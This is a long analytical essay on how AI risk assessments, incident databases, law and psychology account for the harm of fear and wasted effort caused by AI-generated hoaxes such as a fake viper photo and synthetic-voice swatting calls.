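# Counting the Harm of False Belief in AI Risk Assessments

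## What harm from false belief alone means, with cases from AI hoaxes

False-belief harm is damage that occurs only because someone believes something untrue. Students suffer it when they hide from a gunman who does not exist, and so does the police force that spends a morning looking for him. Such harm is older than artificial intelligence. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, dealt for years with a doctored photograph of a seven-headed cobra, which people forwarded first by email and later on WhatsApp. Its helpline now receives AI-generated images of snakes.

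Generative AI has made convincing pictures and voices cheap to make, and hoaxers now use them. Over the same years, researchers, companies and governments have set up ways of counting the damage that AI does or might do, which they use to decide which problems deserve attention and which AI models need safeguards. Deaths, injuries and stolen money fit into these counts more easily than fear of something that never existed, embarrassment, wasted effort or lingering suspicion of real warnings.

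### The Santa Ana viper

On Monday 28 September 2026, a resident of Santa Ana, California, reported a Gaboon viper in a tree in a residential neighbourhood and gave the police a photograph of it. Gaboon vipers are African snakes, four to five feet long. They rarely bite people, but a bite can kill. The police posted a warning on social media that day, asking the public to be aware of their surroundings and keep away from the snake. Ferrara (2026), in *Extremely venomous African viper loose in Southern California neighborhood*, relayed the warning for the television station KTLA. The resident told CBS News the same day that the picture was not AI-generated, according to *Investigation Launches into Phony Report of Venomous Snake in Santa Ana* (2026), on the local news site MyNewsLA. Officers and professional snake handlers searched for the animal.

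*Gaboon Viper Sighting In Orange County CA Deemed False* (Virata, 2026) reports that people online doubted the picture almost as soon as the police issued their bulletin, pointing out that Gaboon vipers are poor climbers. The search went ahead and found nothing. When detectives spoke to the man again on Tuesday, he admitted that AI had generated the photo and that his report was false. MyNewsLA had the admission online by 4:42 that afternoon, in *Report of Venomous Snake on the Loose in Santa Ana was Bogus* (2026). The official alarm had lasted about a day. Some readers will have been alarmed for longer, because The Korea Daily published the original police warning, in *Gaboon viper* (2026), at 4:54, twelve minutes after the correction appeared on MyNewsLA.

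KABC's *Man Who Faked Venomous Snake Story Could Face Arrest* (2026) describes an extensive search for the snake. Police said the search took significant resources, including officers' time and the hire of reptile experts. By the end of the week, they were preparing a file for the district attorney, and a conviction could bring up to a year in jail. There was no snake, so nobody was bitten, and nobody lost money to the hoaxer.

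Evidence of the fear is harder to find. The Star's *AI image of deadly snake sent Santa Ana into panic* (2026) claims panic in its headline, and the police warned in a statement that images like this one can "quickly create unnecessary fear, confusion, and concern in our community". But neither Virata nor KABC quotes a frightened resident. Their articles report who searched, roughly where, and the possible legal consequences, but not whether anyone in the neighbourhood acted on the fear, for example by keeping children indoors on Monday night.

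### Taking the belief away

There is a simple test for how much of this counts as false-belief harm. Hold everything else fixed, remove the belief, and see what damage disappears. In Santa Ana the man still makes his picture and still reports a snake, but everyone who sees the picture knows from the start that no snake is there. The warning goes, and with it the search, the experts' fee and whatever fear the neighbours felt. A picture and a bad joke are left. (Whether the joke would still be an offence is a separate, legal question.)

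For the test to work, believing a hoax has to include taking it seriously enough to act on it, even while doubting it. The Santa Ana police acknowledged that people had suspected AI from the beginning, but said they had to investigate anyway. The University of Washington's police make a similar point about hoax bomb and shooting threats, which reached more than 250 colleges and 100 high schools in a single year. Officers had to treat each threat as real until they could establish otherwise. A dispatcher who thinks a call is probably false still sends a car. If only full conviction counted, the test would leave out most of the police spending on hoaxes.

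The belief must also be absent from the outset, rather than corrected halfway through. Correction ends the fear but can cause embarrassment, while a person who never believed the hoax avoids both.

Calls that imitate a kidnapping show what the test includes and excludes. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a call that a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, received in November 2025 from what appeared to be her mother's number. The caller claimed to be threatening her mother with a gun, and the woman could hear a voice like her mother's in the background. She called 911. Officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and pulled over a car before learning that the call was an AI scam.

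Suppose that nobody pays a ransom in a call of this kind. This is a pure case, meaning that the false belief leads to no theft or injury. If the daughter didn't believe the call, she would hang up, and there would be no terror, emergency call or traffic stop. She might still feel a little uneasy, because she would know that a stranger had got hold of her mother's number and imitated her voice. But that unease is about something true, so the test rightly doesn't count it as harm from false belief.

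Suppose that she sends the money before she finds out. Without the belief she would have kept the money and been spared the terror, so the test by itself does not separate the two harms. But the theft is a different kind of loss, one that banks and police already know how to record, which makes the call a mixed case. The difference is partly one of record-keeping. If she pays, the event enters the fraud statistics with a sum attached, and the hour she spent believing that her mother was about to die can be overlooked. If nobody pays, the event may not be recorded at all.

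Suppose, finally, that the caller really does have the mother and the gun. If the daughter didn't believe the call, she would be calmer, but her mother would be in the same danger. Her distress is not false-belief harm because her belief is true, even though the call might sound and feel the same to her as a hoax. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the threat was real, since the distress can be just as intense in both. Some threats fall in between. A man who owns a weapon and threatens to use it, with no intention of doing so, creates a true belief about what he could do and a false one about what he will do. Only the fear that depends on the false belief counts as false-belief harm.

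In the kidnapping call, the person who believes the lie is also the person harmed. In swatting, someone makes a false emergency report so that armed police go to another person's address. The dispatcher believes the lie, but the family at the address is harmed. They may never hear the lie, and the armed officers who frighten them are real. But the officers came only because the dispatcher believed the report, so the test has to remove the false belief no matter who holds it. Without that belief, the family would not have been frightened. If an officer fires, or a patrol car crashes on the way, the case becomes mixed.

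Swatters have used synthetic voices for some years. Vice reported on a seller known as Torswats, who advertised on the messaging service Telegram, charged $75 to close a school and made the calls in a computer-generated voice. Vice suggested that this method let one person make many threats with little effort. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, covers the same seller and mentions lockdowns, searches and armed police responses, though nobody has identified the exact voice tool. In *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, published by the American broadcaster NPR in November 2026, Diaz (2026) reported that swatters increasingly use AI-generated audio and that the resulting calls are remarkably believable. An FBI public notice describes one series of swatting incidents as part of a coordinated effort against many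 people and places at once, and lists the use of internet phone numbers among the warning signs.

A false belief can harm people even if nobody meant to deceive them. In July 2026, an AI-generated crime alert told people in Waco, Texas, of an officer shooting that turned out to be a training exercise (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). Anyone who feared for that officer, or for themselves, was afraid because of a falsehood.

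### Four kinds of damage and the records they leave

A hoax does harm in stages, some of which are much easier to see afterwards than others. It helps to separate four components: distress while people believe the hoax, shame or a sense of betrayal when they discover it was false, losses from reacting to it, and a later loss of trust.

The first harm is distress. An ordinary hoax call, with no AI voice, caused it on a large scale at a high school in Twin Falls, Idaho. About 1,200 students hid in classrooms and bathrooms for about an hour, texting their parents, while police swept the building's two floors three times (Michigan Public, 2023). In August 2025, an alert about an active shooter interrupted a mass for new students at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. People there feared for their lives until police arrived and found no gunman, according to Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking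 site PolitiFact. In both places, people felt the fear that a real attack would have caused, though for a shorter time, and nobody was shot.

Shame and betrayal begin at about the moment the distress ends. In October 2025, teenagers in several countries sent their parents AI images of a homeless man inside the family home. Police in Round Rock, Texas, received two 911 calls because of this prank, according to Police1. A parent in that position learns within the same minute that there is no intruder and that their own child meant to frighten them. In a scam, the deceiver is a stranger, and the victim may feel ashamed of having fallen for it. Institutions can be embarrassed too. The Santa Ana police told the city about a snake that people online had already said was fake.

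The harm from reacting covers whatever people do because they believe the falsehood, from police time and evacuations to accidents on the way. Police in Newark, New Jersey, searched for monkeys because of pictures that officials later judged to be AI-generated, according to News 12's *Apparent AI-generated photos send Newark police on monkey manhunt*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1479* describes how officers in St. Petersburg, Florida, responded to a woman who falsely reported a burglary and a sexual assault and used a ChatGPT image of a man who did not exist. The database also lists an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which reportedly caused a brief fall in the markets.

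People's reactions to a false belief can also cause injuries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. Its *AI-Generated Animal Images Cause Harm to Wildlife and Humans* (2026) links realistic fake pictures of animals to unsafe encounters and injuries, because the pictures mislead people about how wild animals behave. These are mixed cases, and they are a reason not to treat false-belief harm as purely a matter of feelings.

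The last harm is loss of trust, which may fall on people who had nothing to do with the hoax. A woman who works near the Newark building told News 12 that officers would take their time over a real emergency in case it was AI again, though this was her prediction rather than an observed delay. *Fake police and public safety posts are spreading in San Diego* (Coffey, 2026) reports that police there have seen a rise in fake public-safety posts, some made with AI and others recycling old footage. The police have a related worry about the public, because residents now have to work out which alerts to believe.

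Only the harm from reacting to a hoax is routinely recorded. A dispatch centre logs the call and the units it sent, the reptile expert sends an invoice, the crash produces a police report, and the market dip stays in the price data. This harm is tangible, meaning that it is material and an observer can verify it months later. Some of it is still hard to trace. Round Rock police warned that false reports can delay the response to legitimate calls, but such a delay would appear in a log only as one slow response among others, and somebody would have to connect it to the prank.

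Distress, shame and lost trust are intangible, so no observer can see them directly. They do leave some evidence, such as the messages that students sent from the bathrooms in Twin Falls or the recording of a daughter's 911 call. But measuring them requires asking people how they felt, preferably soon after the hoax and with a comparison group. Measuring lost trust also requires asking people before the hoax. Shame is especially hard to measure because it gives people a reason to keep quiet.

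The recorded size of a hoax therefore depends more on how the authorities responded than on how many people were afraid. In Ireland, the month before the Santa Ana hoax, AI images and videos showed the children's-book character the Cat in the Hat menacing neighbourhoods in Wexford and elsewhere. The images caused public concern, and the police confirmed that they were fake and reassured people. OECD's *Irish Police Debunk AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Hoax* (2026) notes that no physical or legal harm occurred. The search in Santa Ana left records, but they don't show whether more people were frightened there or in Ireland.

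The harm missing from the record could just as well be small. When someone posted an AI-edited picture of a mountain lion to a Sacramento neighbourhood network in June 2026, state wildlife staff quickly spotted the fake. The department told the news site Abridged that it had seen no noticeable increase in AI-generated wildlife reports, only occasional false ones (*‘It’s fake.’ AI-edited images cause real concern over mountain lion*, 2026). Many hoaxes probably cause a few hours of unease before someone corrects them, and have no detectable lasting effect.

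### Where the counting happens

Round Rock police said of the two prank calls that "no one was harmed". That is reasonable in ordinary speech, since nobody was hurt. It becomes a problem when people use "harm" the same way in the tools meant to assess what AI does. Four of these tools matter most.

An AI incident database is a public collection of reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of harm types that people use to label, sort and compare incidents or risks. A misuse evaluation is a test, usually before release, of how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. Testers often look for uplift, the extra ability that the model gives a person compared with the tools that person already had. For a swatter, uplift would be whatever a synthetic voice adds to what the caller could have done without it, and the Twin Falls case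 shows that callers can do a great deal without one. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Such frameworks, and some laws, apply only above a severity threshold, an amount of harm usually stated in deaths or money.

There are signs that these tools sometimes leave false-belief harm out and sometimes include it under another name. The OECD's monitor counted the homeless-man prank as an incident that harmed communities, citing wasted police resources and social disruption (OECD, *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings*, 2025). It classed fake pictures of the actor Jackie Chan's death as only a hazard because the news coverage described no concrete harm (OECD, *AI-Generated Fake Death Images of Jackie Chan Spark Misinformation Online*, 2025). Editors at the AI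 Incident Database have begun to track damage to what they call "epistemic integrity", roughly the conditions under which people can trust what they see. The database's entry on an April 2026 case in Daejeon, South Korea, lists epistemic integrity among the injured parties, next to the emergency services.

Harm can therefore be "missing" from the database in three ways, each with a different remedy. A hoax may never be recorded, in which case more reports need to be collected. It may be recorded as fraud or wasted police time with no mention of the fear it caused, and better labels would help with that. Or the entry may mention the fear but give it no weight, so that an hour of terror for 1,200 students looks the same as a moment's unease over a cartoon cat. Fixing that would take a way of measuring distress and a decision about how much distress should count.

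## Whether fear without injury counts as harm in philosophy and law

Asking what would have happened without the false belief shows which effects of a hoax depend on it, but not whether those effects are harm. If nobody had believed the caller, the students in Twin Falls would have had an ordinary hour of lessons. Someone could accept that and still say the students were not harmed, because nobody was shot. Philosophers disagree about whether fear without injury is harm, and so do judges, who have to decide whether frightened people can claim compensation.

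### Bad experiences and invaded interests

The removal test is a version of a standard definition of harm that Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, calls the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Unruh separates this from the question of whether someone is worse off overall. A footballer who twists an ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall because of the bonus, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Similarly, if a school discovered during a false alarm that its doors don't lock, the discovery would be useful, but the children's fear would still count as harm.

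The definition doesn't specify what makes a person better or worse off. On the experience view, only how life feels matters. Fear therefore counts in proportion to how strong it is and how long it lasts, whether or not the danger is real. A deception that the victim never discovers, and that never changes how anything feels, does not count.

Thomas Nagel objected to this view in his essay *Death* (1970). He imagined a man who never learns that his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. On the experience view, nothing bad has happened to him. Nagel thought this view had the explanation backwards. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that it is bad even if the victim never discovers it.

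Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), also tests the view that only experience matters. The machine would give people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. If the view were right, people would have no reason to refuse, yet many would. Nozick concluded that people want to do things, not just to feel as if they are doing them. Defenders of the experience view reply that people may be reluctant because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they already have.

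The main rival is the view that harm is a setback to a person's interests. Joel Feinberg set out a version of this view in *Harm and Self-Interest* and later developed it in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things needed for almost any kind of life, such as health and enough money. Others come from long-range aims like raising a family or writing a book. A passing wish creates no interest, and neither does a football fan's intense desire for a win. Feinberg wrote that people are "commonly enough disappointed, dissatisfied, even frustrated without suffering harm".

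Feinberg also distinguished getting what one wants from feeling satisfied, and noted that false beliefs can lead a person to have one without the other. One of his examples is a man who spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses a month before he dies. His friends hide the news and he dies contented. Feinberg thought it fairly uncontroversial that this man has suffered grievous harm. By the same reasoning, a founder who is falsely told that his thriving institution has collapsed briefly suffers great distress, but his interest in the institution's success is not harmed.

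This view handles Nagel's betrayed man and Nozick's machine well, but it has more trouble with hoaxes, because both examples involve pleasant falsehoods and most hoaxes are unpleasant. Suppose Nozick's machine instead made someone believe for an hour that she was about to be shot, then released her with no lasting effects. Most people would pay a lot to avoid that hour. The experience view easily explains why, whereas someone who looks only at her long-range aims will find them all intact afterwards.

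She might count as harmed on Feinberg's account. His essay mentions an interest in avoiding hurt feelings and embarrassment. *Harm to Others* lists emotional stability and "the absence of groundless anxieties" among the interests that everyone has, in a passage that Solove and Citron (2018) quote in *Risk and Anxiety*. A hoax produces groundless anxiety, so weeks of fear would probably count as harm on Feinberg's account, while a few minutes' fright might not, because it barely affects a person's emotional stability. Following Feinberg, Cohen (2018) similarly argues in *Harm* that open discussion does not harm people merely by making them feel hurt.

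Feinberg's account also counts damage that the victim never feels. He wrote that a libel spread about him among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country would harm his interest in his reputation even if he never heard of it. This harm passes the removal test because the strangers' scorn depends on their believing the libel. An AI-generated video that ruins someone's reputation among people she will never meet is the same kind of case. Nagel's betrayed man is a less clear case. His friends would despise him whether or not he was fooled, so their contempt is not false-belief harm. But he keeps giving them his time and trust, and that does depend on his false belief.

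In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) distinguished unpleasant feelings that require no belief, such as pain and nausea, from "belief-mediated" ones, such as fear, shame and grief, which arise because the person believes something. This distinction bears directly on hoaxes. She argued that people have a right that others not cause them the first kind of distress, but she did not extend that right to the second, even though humiliation can be far worse than a minor pain. One reason she gave is that people can have belief-mediated feelings irrationally and bear some responsibility for them. If a man flies into a rage because he thinks a stranger's sneeze was aimed at him, the stranger has not wronged him.

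All the distress in false-belief harm is belief-mediated, so Thomson's argument seems to exclude it. But her reasoning fits the sneeze example better than the hoax, because the Twin Falls students were not irrational given what they had heard, and the caller had invented the danger. Thomson was also asking what people may demand of one another. That is a separate question from how much the students suffered, which would be the same even if nobody had wronged them.

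### A practical joke in Limehouse

In 1897 an English judge decided a case in which almost all the harm came from a false belief. Thomas Wilkinson, landlord of the Albion pub in Limehouse, east London, had gone to the races. A regular customer called Downton told Wilkinson's wife that her husband had broken both legs in an accident, and that she should go in a cab with two pillows to bring him home. Downton meant this as a joke to amuse the other drinkers, but Mrs Wilkinson fell ill from the shock.

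The UK Supreme Court's *James Rhodes v OPO* (2015) goes through the judge's reasoning in *Wilkinson v Downton* at length. The cost of sending for the husband was easy to deal with, since a person who loses money by acting on a lie can recover it as damages for deceit. The illness was harder because Mrs Wilkinson fell ill from hearing what Downton told her, not from acting on it. The jury valued the illness, together with her husband's loss of her services, at £100, but there was no settled legal basis for making Downton pay.

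Mr Justice Wright held that Downton had "wilfully done an act calculated to cause physical harm", and that this was a wrong in itself. By "calculated" the judge meant likely. Downton had wished nobody ill, but almost anyone would be badly shaken by such news, so the judge treated him as having intended the result. He declined to follow an 1888 Privy Council decision about a gatekeeper at a level crossing who had let a woman's buggy through in front of a train. The train missed her, but she became ill from the terror. The Privy Council refused her claim, holding that sudden terror without physical injury was not an ordinary consequence of the gatekeeper's carelessness.

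In 1919 the Court of Appeal approved *Wilkinson v Downton* and ruled in favour of a French woman who suffered a nervous illness after a private detective's assistant posed as a police officer and told her she was suspected of writing to a German spy. There seem to have been no reported English cases on the rule for about seventy years after that.

*Rhodes* involved no lie. The pianist James Rhodes had written a memoir describing the sexual abuse he suffered as a boy. His former wife feared that it would damage their vulnerable young son and relied on *Wilkinson v Downton* to try to stop publication. The Supreme Court allowed the book and restated the rule. A claimant must show that the defendant directed words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse, that the defendant actually intended to cause physical harm or severe distress, and that the claimant suffered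 physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. Recklessness does not satisfy the intent requirement, and judges may no longer treat a result as intended merely because it was likely.

The illness requirement decides most hoax claims. A victim who is terrified for an hour but develops no diagnosable condition gets no damages under this rule, however cruel the lie. Lord Neuberger, who agreed with the result in *Rhodes*, was uneasy about this. He reasoned that if the act is wrongful because it is intended to cause significant distress, it is hard to see why the victim should have to prove something worse than significant distress. The court did not settle the point because nobody in the case had argued it.

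The judges also differed about hoaxes aimed at a crowd. Lady Hale and Lord Toulson thought a group could be the target, and gave the example of someone who falsely shouts "fire" in a cinema. Lord Neuberger would have excluded statements meant to upset a large group with no particular person in mind. A fake picture posted to a whole town could therefore be included or excluded.

American law is more generous in principle. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which 45 states accepted, a person is liable for severe emotional distress caused by "extreme and outrageous conduct", even if the victim does not become ill. In its commentary, the institute stresses that courts keep such claims rare by strictly requiring both extreme conduct and severe distress.

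### Threats and careless mistakes

Under the long-established tort of assault, a person is liable for making someone expect immediate violence, even if no blow lands. The victim need not fall ill or even be afraid. The expectation can also be false. For example, a robber who points a toy gun at a shopkeeper commits an assault if the shopkeeper thinks it is real. Lord Neuberger noted in *Rhodes* that judges take injured feelings into account when they set damages for assault, as they do for defamation and invasion of privacy.

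The common law has never treated fear as too vague to recognise, but it limits assault to threats of immediate force, normally by the person making the threat. Someone who phones a school from another state to report an invented gunman does not easily fit that pattern, although the children hiding in the bathrooms may be more frightened than a shopkeeper threatened in person.

Claims for distress face the strictest rules when the defendant was merely careless. In negligence cases, English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness and do not compensate grief or sorrow alone. Judges have defended this by saying that grief and distress, unlike psychiatric illness, are part of normal life. Australia's High Court has also pointed to the danger of encouraging litigation. Under these rules, people in Waco who were merely upset by the AI-generated report of an officer shooting would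 be unlikely to recover anything, because nobody seems to have meant to deceive them. The majority in *Rhodes* thought there might be good social reasons to be harsher on a person who deliberately tells a harmful false story than on one who carelessly passes it on. That distinction concerns blame, and a person who believes the story can be just as frightened in either case.

### Anxiety in American federal courts

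In the United States, there is also a dispute over who may sue at all. To sue in a federal court, a person must have an injury that is "concrete", personal to them, and either actual or imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights activists challenged a law that widened government surveillance of foreigners. They believed that the government would intercept their conversations with contacts abroad, and some had paid to travel and talk in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they could not show that the interception was happening or "certainly impending".

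*Risk and Anxiety* traces how lower courts then used *Clapper* against data breach victims who feared that thieves would use their stolen details. Most judges called the fear speculative. One court accepted that the fears might be rational but still found no injury. Another said it was irrelevant that the plaintiffs claimed the breach had made them almost ten times more likely to suffer identity theft. When people spent money on credit monitoring, judges often said they were manufacturing an injury so they could sue. Three federal appeals courts did find an injury, in cases where hackers had clearly targeted the data or someone had already tried to misuse it.

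In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people in its files as potential terrorists. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court had "no trouble" finding that these people had a concrete injury, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* explains that an intangible harm can be concrete if it bears a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, and this harm resembled defamation. The other 6,332 people could not claim damages over the inaccurate files, because the false label had stayed inside the company. Four justices dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* summarises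 Justice Thomas's argument for them that violating a person's legal rights should be enough to sue, even without a concrete injury.

The majority was closer to Feinberg than to the experience view. It held that the 1,853 people were injured because strangers had received a false and damaging statement about them, regardless of how they felt, as in Feinberg's example of the distant libel. The majority also compared the rest of the class to a motorist who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and never meets him. Thomson had used a similar example, in which she plays Russian roulette on a man who never learns of it. She thought this plainly wrong but could find no reason to say it had harmed him.

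Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron have repeatedly criticized these decisions. *Risk and Anxiety*, published three years before *TransUnion*, also uses the example of a reckless driver. They accept that a driver who hits nobody injures nobody, but point out that the danger from him soon passes, while thieves can keep stolen data for years. They also ask why a court could value Hulk Hogan's distress over a published sex tape at $115 million when the anxiety of people whose financial details have been stolen is worth nothing. After *TransUnion*, their *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021) argued that the court had in effect nullified a central means of enforcing many privacy laws.

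*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) points out that American courts have accepted distress alone as harm in privacy cases for so long that judges often don't discuss it, though they doubt it almost everywhere else. It divides psychological harm into distress (painful feelings such as fear and embarrassment) and disturbance (interruption and lost peace of mind). Courts disagree even about very small disturbances. One appeals court thought a single unwanted text message was too trivial to count, while another held that the buzzing of a phone could be enough. Citron and Solove list manipulation separately, as a harm to a person's autonomy. This is close to what some AI researchers call process harm, the wrong done by manipulating someone at all.

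The data-breach cases are an imperfect guide to hoaxes. People whose data has been stolen fear something that may still happen, and they are usually right that thieves have the data. A hoax victim's belief is false, and the fear is over by the time of any lawsuit, so a judge would not need to guess about the future. The judge would still have to decide whether the fear itself is a concrete injury, which *TransUnion* left open even for fear about a future risk, as JD Supra noted. Victims of the worst hoaxes could at least cite the long-standing claim for outrageous conduct as a traditional parallel, but someone who spent an uneasy evening looking out for a snake would have much less to cite.

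### Laws against the false message

Legislators can remove the need to prove harm by criminalising the message itself. Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, information that the sender knows to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. The likely audience includes anyone who could foreseeably come across the message, or see it after someone else has shared it. The sender need not have a particular victim in mind, so the offence covers the kind of hoax on a crowd that divided the judges in *Rhodes*. In England and Wales the maximum prison term is currently six months. The offence came into force on 31 January 2024, according to Antoniou.

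The offence does not require anyone to be harmed, or even to believe the message. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that the Act does not define "non-trivial", and that it will be hard to prove that a sender knew a message was false. Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the offence is broader than the ones before it. *The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences*, written while the Act was still a bill, held that it raised the threshold for a crime, while Taylor Wessing thought the range of intended harm looked wider. Both readings have some support. The new wording seems to leave out false electronic messages sent to cause mere "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", which an earlier offence covered, but it expressly includes physical harm.

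The American hoax statute, 18 U.S.C. 1038, is narrower in subject and much harsher. According to the text reproduced in TRAC's *False information and hoaxes*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, it applies to false information that people may reasonably believe and that indicates one of a list of serious crimes, chiefly involving explosives, firearms, biological or chemical weapons, or terrorism. A false report of a gunman could fall under it, but a false report of a snake would not, which is one reason the Santa Ana case went to a local prosecutor. The maximum sentence is five years, rising to twenty if someone is seriously injured and to life if someone dies.

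The statute also lets anyone who spends money on an emergency response to the hoax sue the hoaxer for it, and it requires a court that convicts the hoaxer to order repayment to state and local governments and to non-profit fire and rescue services. Congress provided no equivalent payment for the people who were frightened. A false message is enough for a conviction, but the maximum sentence rises above five years only if someone is injured or killed. One clause does cover something close to Downton's joke, by making it a separate crime to lie about the death, injury or capture of an American service member during a war.

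Prosecutors use both laws sparingly. The Free Speech Union, a British group that campaigns against the false communications offence, has counted 23 prosecutions for it. TRAC recorded 18 prosecutions and four convictions under the American statute between October 2025 and March 2026. Neither total shows how many cases involved AI, and prosecutors can charge hoaxers under other laws. The totals would be a poor guide to how often hoaxes frighten people even if every hoaxer were caught, because British prosecutors have to prove what the sender intended but not that anyone was afraid.

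### Which of the courts' reasons apply to a risk assessment

Courts have practical reasons for limiting claims about fear. Each reason needs checking before it is applied to estimates of the damage from AI hoaxes, because the person making the estimate isn't holding a defendant liable or awarding compensation.

Fear is easy to fake, and Citron and Solove trace the usual American rule against distress damages for broken contracts partly to worries about fabricated claims. A judge has to decide whether one person seeking money is telling the truth, and a psychiatric diagnosis provides some outside evidence. A risk assessor mostly doesn't need a diagnosis. The assessor can survey a few hundred people and average their answers, so one exaggerated answer matters little, and nobody is paid for giving it. Good evidence is still necessary, because other people have reasons to distort it. A newspaper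 may prefer to report a panic, and the developer of the image generator may prefer to report that there was none.

Judges also worry about the number of claims. Lord Hoffmann, in an earlier case that *Rhodes* discusses, observed that people in workplaces all over the country constantly say things in order to distress or humiliate others. He called this "appalling manners" and doubted that litigation was always the right response. Every lawsuit takes up a court's time, so a rule that lets in a million small claims may be unworkable even if all of them are honest. For a risk assessor, a million honest reports of fear would be an important finding, though adding up many small harms is a harder problem. The editors of an incident database also have limited time, and could lose sight of serious events among thousands of brief frights. That is a reason to record small harms in bulk or set a minimum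 size, but it doesn't show that small harms are worth nothing.

Liability can also be out of proportion to the fault. The majority in *Rhodes* imagined a man who insults his neighbour in a quarrel, expecting only to annoy him, but causes a psychiatric illness. They thought it would be unfair to make him pay. Much of the law described above, including the requirements of intention and of a chosen target, serves to keep the burden on defendants fair. Estimating damage requires none of it. If the Waco alert and the Santa Ana photograph frightened equal numbers of people equally badly, the fear they caused was equally harmful, though only one involved a liar. Intention still matters for prediction, since a malicious hoaxer may try again, and for choosing a remedy.

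The judges' remark that distress is part of normal life is useful to an assessor because it implies a baseline. Some of Santa Ana's residents would have slept badly that Monday without the hoax, so an assessor should count only the distress that the hoax added. But that distress should not be valued at zero just because distress is common, since health economists count colds, which are also part of normal life.

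Free speech is the hardest of these reasons to classify. In *Rhodes* the Supreme Court said that the right to report the truth "is justification in itself", and Lord Neuberger wanted the rule kept clear of heated arguments, polemical journalism and hostile biographies. The definition of false-belief harm already excludes distress at the truth, so Rhodes's memoir would not count however much it upset his son. It also excludes most novels and satire, as long as readers know what they are reading. Recording that a false picture frightened people does not silence anyone, but a developer or regulator who acts on the total may restrict speech. If a high count leads a company to block realistic pictures of dangerous animals, the block will affect film-makers and teachers as well as hoaxers. They could reasonably object to the block, but their objection would not justify recording less fear than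 there was.

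## How belief in an absent danger harms mind and body

People react to the danger they believe they are in, whether or not it exists. The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman gave the best-known explanation in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984). They argued that stress comes from a person's judgement of an event, which they called an appraisal, and not from the event alone.

Appraisal has two parts. In primary appraisal, people judge whether an event threatens something they care about, and how badly. In secondary appraisal, they judge what they can do about it. Stress is greatest when people see a serious threat and few good ways to deal with it. Neither judgement has to be slow or deliberate, and despite the names, the second can begin before the first is complete.

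A woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who heard an imitation of her mother's voice on the phone would have judged that her mother's life was at stake and that she could do little except call 911. Whether or not the danger is real, a judgement like that makes the nervous system trigger a release of adrenaline within seconds, which raises heart rate and blood pressure. A slower hormonal chain releases cortisol over the following minutes.

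A correction works by changing the appraisal, so it helps only people who believe it. Even then the body takes time to settle, and some people go on worrying. In 2006 the psychologist Jos Brosschot and colleagues proposed that worry prolongs the stress response because it keeps a threat in mind when the threat is absent. Someone who lies awake suspecting that a cancelled missile alert was real is still suffering from a falsehood. It is harder to classify the worry of someone whom the alert reminded that hostile countries do have missiles. That worry is about something true, but the person might have slept well if they had known from the first minute that the alert was a mistake.

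### Expecting a shock and receiving one

Experimenters often use the threat of an electric shock to study fear of something that has not happened. *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* describes a typical procedure. Each volunteer first helps set the shock to a level they rate four out of five for unpleasantness. They then do a computer task in six blocks. The screen is blue in the three safe blocks, when no shock can come, and red in the other three, when a shock may come at any moment whatever the volunteer does. Each red block contains only one shock, so a volunteer spends half the task expecting shocks but receives just three. The researchers can therefore compare long periods of dread and safety with little interference from the shocks themselves.

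The threat in that procedure is real, since a shock does arrive. A shock that volunteers expect but never receive is closer to a hoax. The British Psychological Society, summarising earlier experiments, reports that anxiety rose as an unavoidable shock drew nearer and persisted even after people learned it was a false alarm.

De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, measured how stress depends on what a person believes about the chance of a shock. Their 45 volunteers played 320 rounds of a game, each time seeing one of two rocks and guessing whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was a snake, the player got a painful shock to the left hand, even after a correct guess. The odds of a snake changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so players had to keep learning them. They guessed correctly 68% of the time.

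The researchers used each player's guesses to estimate how likely the player thought a shock was at each moment. If that probability is *p*, the player's uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). It is zero when the player is sure either way, 0.09 when the probability is 10% or 90%, and highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%. Every few rounds, the players rated how stressed they felt. The researchers predicted each rating from the previous rating, the number of shocks since then and the current uncertainty.

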